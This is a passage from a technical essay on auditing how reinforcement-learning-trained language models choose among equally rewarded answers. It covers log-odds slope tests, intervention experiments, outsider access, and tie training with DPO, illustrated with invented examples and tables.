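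The auditor therefore has to check some accepted answers independently. Moya and colleagues use such checks to correct training, weighting each error by the inverse of the chance that the answer was checked. An auditor could estimate the number of errors in the same way. If each accepted answer has a one-in-ten chance of being checked, each error found counts as ten. This works only if the checks are reliable and every accepted answer has some chance of being checked.

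### Comparing the odds

As explained earlier, the best policy under both an anchor and an entropy bonus has log-odds between equally rewarded answers that are β/(α+β) times the reference policy's. An auditor can check for this relationship by plotting each tied pair as a point, with the reference policy's log-odds on the horizontal axis and the trained model's on the vertical axis. At the optimum, the points lie on a line through the origin with a slope of β/(α+β), which is 1 with an anchor alone and 0 with a bonus alone. This test follows from the formulas and is not an established auditing method. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* contains the closest published use of the comparison, analysing a penalty for changing the log-odds between two accepted answers.

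For example, if a developer reports α = 0.01 and β = 0.03, the slope should be 0.75. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Tied pair, from four different prompts | Reference log-odds | Predicted log-odds | Measured log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two proofs | 2.48 | 1.86 | 2.45 |
| Two sorting programs | 1.79 | 1.34 | 1.84 |
| Two translations | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Two restaurants | −1.10 | −0.82 | −1.12 |

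The best-fitting line through the origin has a slope of 1.00, so the bonus had no visible effect on these choices. Perhaps the program applied the bonus to each next token rather than to whole answers, or training stopped before the bonus could have much effect. Either way, the developer would be wrong to say that it made the model more even-handed.

A slope of 1 doesn't prove that the anchor was responsible, because natural-gradient training keeps the starting odds without any penalty. Ordinary softmax updates leave a different pattern. In the proof example, by the time the error rate falls to 1%, training without an anchor or a bonus has multiplied the log-odds by 1.62 for induction over pairing, 1.27 for induction over handshakes and 1.14 for pairing over handshakes. These points don't lie on one line through the origin because, in the equation from Sinha and colleagues, the drift depends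 on the size of the two probabilities as well as their ratio.

The plot can also reveal a hidden difference in reward. Suppose the auditor always puts the shorter answer first, and every point lies 0.5 above the expected line. If α + β is 0.04, this corresponds to an extra reward of 0.02 for short answers, so the pairs were never tied and the extra reward determined the choice.

An auditor with access to both models can calculate the log-odds exactly for fixed texts by adding the log-probabilities of the tokens. The auditor has to sample to compare ideas that can be worded in many ways. The standard error of the log-odds is then about √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of times the two ideas appear. It is 0.15 with 600 induction proofs and 50 handshake proofs in 1,000 samples, and 0.47 with 60 and 5 in 100 samples.

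Sampling noise in the reference policy's log-odds makes the fitted slope too flat, which can look like the effect of an entropy bonus. Sampling the two models at different temperatures also distorts the slope. For a single choice, sampling the reference at temperature 1 and the trained model at 0.7 would turn a slope of 1 into 1.43.

### Changing one thing at a time

Several tie-breakers can produce the same odds, so a developer has to change part of the training and run it again to find out which one caused them.

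| Change | What the result would reveal | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the reference but keep the starting policy | Tied odds follow the new reference if the anchor decides them, and stay the same if the starting policy does | Training |
| Vary α and β | Tied odds should depend only on their ratio, while near-ties should also depend on their size | Training |
| Change the random seed | Differences between runs show the role of chance | Training |
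| Duplicate an action | Under an entropy bonus, the copies together gain probability | Training |
| Add a dominated action | A new equilibrium shows that noise on useless actions affects the choice | Training |
| Multiply one player's rewards | A move to that player's favourite equilibrium suggests quantal response, since risk dominance ignores scale | Training |
| Pair agents from separate runs | Lower scores show that the runs learned different conventions | Use of both agents |

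*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) reports an experiment of the second type. It trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, with six values of β from 0.001 to 0.3. On a task called PantryPlan, the model trained with the strongest anchor scored 0.931 for diversity among correct solutions, close to the starting model's 0.91, and solved 82.5% of problems within eight attempts. On another task, MathIR, it solved only 20.7% with the same anchor, compared with 81.6% for a method that keeps retraining on correct solutions found earlier. A strong anchor can thus preserve variety with little loss in performance on one task and prevent most of the learning on another.

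Duplicating an action distinguishes an entropy bonus from an anchor only if the developer divides the action's reference probability between the copies. Under a weak entropy bonus alone, adding a second copy of the handshake proof raises the proof's total probability from a third to half. Under an anchor, the total stays at about 5% if the reference probability is divided this way, but nearly doubles if each copy gets the original's full reference weight.

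Rescaling rewards can mislead an auditor who doesn't know the training algorithm. Multiplying a single agent's rewards by ten should leave exact ties unchanged and multiply the effect of any hidden reward difference by ten. But the version of GRPO that Lochab and colleagues describe divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation, which cancels the rescaling. The auditor then couldn't tell from an unchanged result whether the answers were tied.

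The slope test doesn't apply directly to coordination games, because the value of an action depends on what the other agents do. The developer can instead vary the reference in small steps and look for a jump in the outcome. In the earlier stag hunt, the jump should come when the reference's probability of stag passes 3/4. In Kuhn poker, where Leal's tests separated the reference from the starting strategy, the outcome should change smoothly for most references.

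Auditors can test for the hidden choice by pairing agents from different training runs, which requires no access to the training process. Suppose developers train ten pairs of hospital robots, and six pairs learn to meet at the north door and four at the south. Every robot scores perfectly with its own partner. But if we match robots from different runs, 24 of the 45 combinations of runs fail because the robots go to different doors. The same test would reveal nothing in a two-player zero-sum game, where strategies from different equilibria still form an equilibrium when combined.

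### What an outsider can check

Anyone can measure the log-odds if the developer releases the weights of both the final model and its reference. But the reference is often a supervised model that the developer keeps private, so outsiders can only compare the final model with the base model. Suppose supervised fine-tuning lowered the odds of induction over handshakes from 12:1 to 3:1, and reinforcement learning then preserved them. Comparing the final model with the base model would give a slope of ln 3/ln 12, or 0.44. An outsider might infer an entropy bonus slightly stronger than the anchor, although there was no bonus.

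An outsider who can only query a model can discover that it nearly always recommends the same restaurant, and can check whether a new version recommends a different one. Finding the cause requires the developer's help. Open weights let an outsider train the model further, but repeating the original training run still requires its data and code.

### Where an audit can go wrong

An auditor who measures a model before training has finished may attribute a choice to the objective that the objective would undo with more training. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) separates the effect of the objective from that of the training process using the probability that two random samples give the same answer. Suppose a developer wants an even split of the three proofs, trains with an anchor, and ends up with 86.7% induction, 12.0% pairing and 1.2% handshakes. Two samples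 match with probability 0.77. They would match with probability 0.50 at the anchored optimum and 0.33 under an even split. So 0.17 of the excess over an even split comes from the objective and 0.26 from the training process. If the slope is still changing between saved versions of the model, the auditor can't yet treat it as evidence about the optimum.

A single run can also make a chance result look like a preference. When Lochab and colleagues gave three correct outputs equal starting probabilities, one always took over, but which one varied between runs. If two outputs were equally likely to win, five runs would still all agree one time in sixteen. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeated a simulation with eight randomly generated base models. In all eight, nearly every output became valid while entropy fell towards zero, so the collapse wasn't specific to one starting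 point. A developer also needs several runs from the same starting point to learn whether chance decides which answer wins.

Tests that score one output at a time miss the choice. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) points out that a model that has collapsed onto a few good answers still does well on such tests, because each answer is good. Bajaj cites a study in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluations while the diversity of outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. Detecting this collapse requires sampling many answers to the same prompt and measuring how they differ.

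Bajaj also describes a bug in TRL, a popular open-source training library. In the correction to GRPO's KL term, one setting replaced each token's own ratio with the average ratio over the response. Loss and reward looked normal, and a contributor found the error only by comparing the code with DeepSeek-V3's published specification. Bajaj says no measurement during training could have revealed the bug, but also lists auditing the individual token ratios as a way to detect it. The example supports checking what a penalty does as well as whether loss and reward look normal. Bajaj doesn't measure how much the bug changed any model's behaviour.

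Leaving the expected line can be an improvement. In an example from *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, a checker accepts one correct answer and one mistaken answer. Suppose the reference model gives each answer half the time and the trained model gives the correct one 80% of the time. Restoring the reference model's odds would put this pair back on the expected line but raise the error rate from 20% to 50%.

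### Training on ties

If the audit finds an unwanted choice, the developer can add the missing consideration to the reward or change the reference. The developer can also use MARA or preference matching, described earlier, to target a particular spread of answers, or use tie training to teach the model which differences should not affect its choices.

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) developed it in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* to address a problem with learning from human preferences. Suppose better answers tend to be longer. Length doesn't make an answer better, but it helps predict which answer people chose, so training may reward length as well as quality. The model can then fail on questions where the best answer is short.

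They analyse direct preference optimisation (DPO) for a model that scores answers by a weighted sum of features, assuming that training changes the scores only slightly. Take one feature for quality and one for length. Let q and s be the average amounts by which the preferred answer exceeds the rejected one in quality and in length, and let c be the average product of the two gaps. If we choose units so that the average squared gap is 1 for both features, their solution gives

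weight on length ∝ (s − cq)/(1 − c²)

weight on quality ∝ (q − cs)/(1 − c²).

Length can therefore affect the model's choices in two ways. A positive s, meaning that preferred answers are longer on average, raises the weight on length, while a positive c, meaning that better answers tend to be longer, lowers it. If s were zero, a positive c alone would make the weight on length negative, and the model would favour short answers. With invented values of q = 0.4, s = 0.3 and c = 0.5, the weights on length and quality are in the ratio 0.13 to 0.33. More data of the same kind gives better estimates of q, s and c but doesn't change their true values, so the weight on length remains.

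In *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post about this research, Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026) say that preference training makes AIs care about every feature that correlates with true value in training. The formula supports a weaker claim. If s were 0.2, the two effects would cancel and length would get no weight. With unlimited data, they cancel completely if people's choices follow the model that DPO fits and depend only on the quality features. The problem persists only if length carries information about people's choices that the quality features miss. This is likely in practice, since no set of features captures quality perfectly.

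Tie training adds pairs of answers that are equally good but differ in irrelevant ways. The developer labels one of them as preferred at random, or includes the pair twice with opposite labels. The loss function stays the same. If m is the margin by which the model favours the first answer, the average loss over the two labels is

½ ln(1 + e^(−m)) + ½ ln(1 + e^m).

This loss is smallest when the margin m is zero. At m = 2, the loss is 0.13 if the label agrees with the model and 2.13 if it doesn't, so on balance training shrinks the margin. Because the two answers are equally good, training can do this only by reducing the weight on irrelevant features. In the invented example, if ties make up a quarter of the pairs and have the same average squared gap in length as the other pairs, the weight on length falls from 0.13 to 0.09 and the weight on quality rises from 0.33 to 0.35.

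A margin of zero doesn't mean that the model gives both answers equally often. In DPO, the margin is

m = β{ln[π(y₁)/π(y₂)] − ln[ρ(y₁)/ρ(y₂)]},

so it is zero when the trained model has the same odds as the reference. *Harness-Aware Distillation for Small Language Model Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction. Labelling pairs equally in both directions leads to an even split if the loss has no reference, and to the reference's odds if it has one. Tie training with DPO therefore moves tied pairs back towards the line with slope 1. It removes preferences that training added but keeps any that the reference already had. A developer who wants an even split needs a different reference or a loss without one.

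### Does tie training work in a language model?

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about 1 billion parameters. The model had to choose the better of two invented hotels. A hotel's true value depended on its price, distance and rating, but not on details such as building age, lobby size and number of employees. In the training data, these irrelevant details were strongly correlated with value. The researchers then tested the model on data where the correlation was the same, absent or reversed. For the ties, they chose pairs of hotels with nearly equal value but very different irrelevant details.

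| Accuracy | Same correlation | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| DPO with ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

The model trained with ties saw more data, but Thornley and colleagues report that adding the same number of ties with less contrast raised accuracy under the reversed correlation only to 77%, so the kind of tie mattered. Oddly, the tie-trained model did better with the correlation reversed than with no correlation. If it ignored the irrelevant details, it should do equally well on both tests, so either the tests differed in difficulty or training overcorrected.

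The main limitation is that someone has to know which answers are equally good. If judges can't tell a convincing answer from a correct one, they will label some unequal pairs as ties and teach the model to ignore a difference that matters. Ties were easy to identify in the hotel data because the researchers defined the true value themselves. They haven't yet shown that the method works on natural preference data or on large models, and their theory doesn't cover reinforcement learning with an automatic checker. Collecting ties could still take little extra work. Thornley and colleagues suggest letting judges say that two answers are about equally good, and suspect that some companies already collect these judgments and discard the tied pairs.

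An audit can help choose which ties to use. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) ranks candidate pairs by the size of their margin, which can be calculated from the probabilities of the trained model and the reference alone. The pairs with the largest margins are those furthest from the line with slope 1. On a similar hotel task with the same Llama model, 500 ties chosen this way gave 92.1% accuracy when the correlation was reversed, against 74.6% for 500 chosen at random. On a task where safe answers usually contained more emojis during training, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%.

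But a real difference in quality can also produce a large margin. On natural data, this method might select exactly the pairs that judges had wrongly called ties. Moya, Matlia and colleagues avoided the problem by constructing the ties themselves, and acknowledge that using natural data would require reliable ways to change an answer without changing its value.

### What a public statement could contain

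A developer could publish the chosen rule in a few lines. The entries in this example are invented.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Intended rule | Keep the supervised model's mix of correct methods |
| Reason | Students need different methods, and none did better in trials |
| What counts as one option | A method of solution, however the model words it |
| Reference policy | The supervised model, fixed throughout training |
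| Penalties | Reverse KL in the reward, estimator K1, β = 0.02, no entropy bonus |
| Measured result | Slope of 0.94 over 400 tied pairs, ranging from 0.89 to 0.98 across five seeds |
| Known exceptions | Slope of 1.6 on geometry problems |

The estimator and its position matter because Shah and colleagues found that the same β can keep the policy close to the reference model in one program and only add noise in another. For agents that work with others, the statement would name the convention and the people it affects. For example, a hospital could say that its robots meet at the south door because patients sleep beside the north door.

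One objection is that retraining a large model for every row of the intervention table would take far too much compute. Measuring the odds takes much less. Comparing 400 pairs of fixed texts requires 1,600 evaluations, one for each text under each model. If the options are ideas rather than fixed texts, drawing 1,000 samples from both models for each of 400 prompts requires 800,000 responses. A developer could reserve this sampling for high-stakes choices and run the interventions on smaller models, although a small model may not break ties in the same way as a large one.

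Companies may also want to keep their training methods secret. They could publish the intended rule and the measured slope, and show the coefficients only to an independent auditor. The slope gives the ratio of α to β, but not their sizes. Some secrecy may also protect users. If restaurant owners learned that a model spreads its recommendations evenly over listings, they could list the same restaurant several times. It would be better to count duplicate listings as one option, because owners might discover the pattern anyway.

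The hardest objection to answer is that the slope is falsely precise. A slope of 0.94 is an average over whichever prompts the auditor chose, so it may not describe the whole model. For example, a model could preserve the mix of proofs while recommending only one restaurant. A developer could also improve the published figure by testing easy cases. Reporting separate results for each kind of question, with prompts chosen by someone other than the developer, would make that harder. If the points don't fit a line, the developer should publish the frequencies of the answers instead of a slope.
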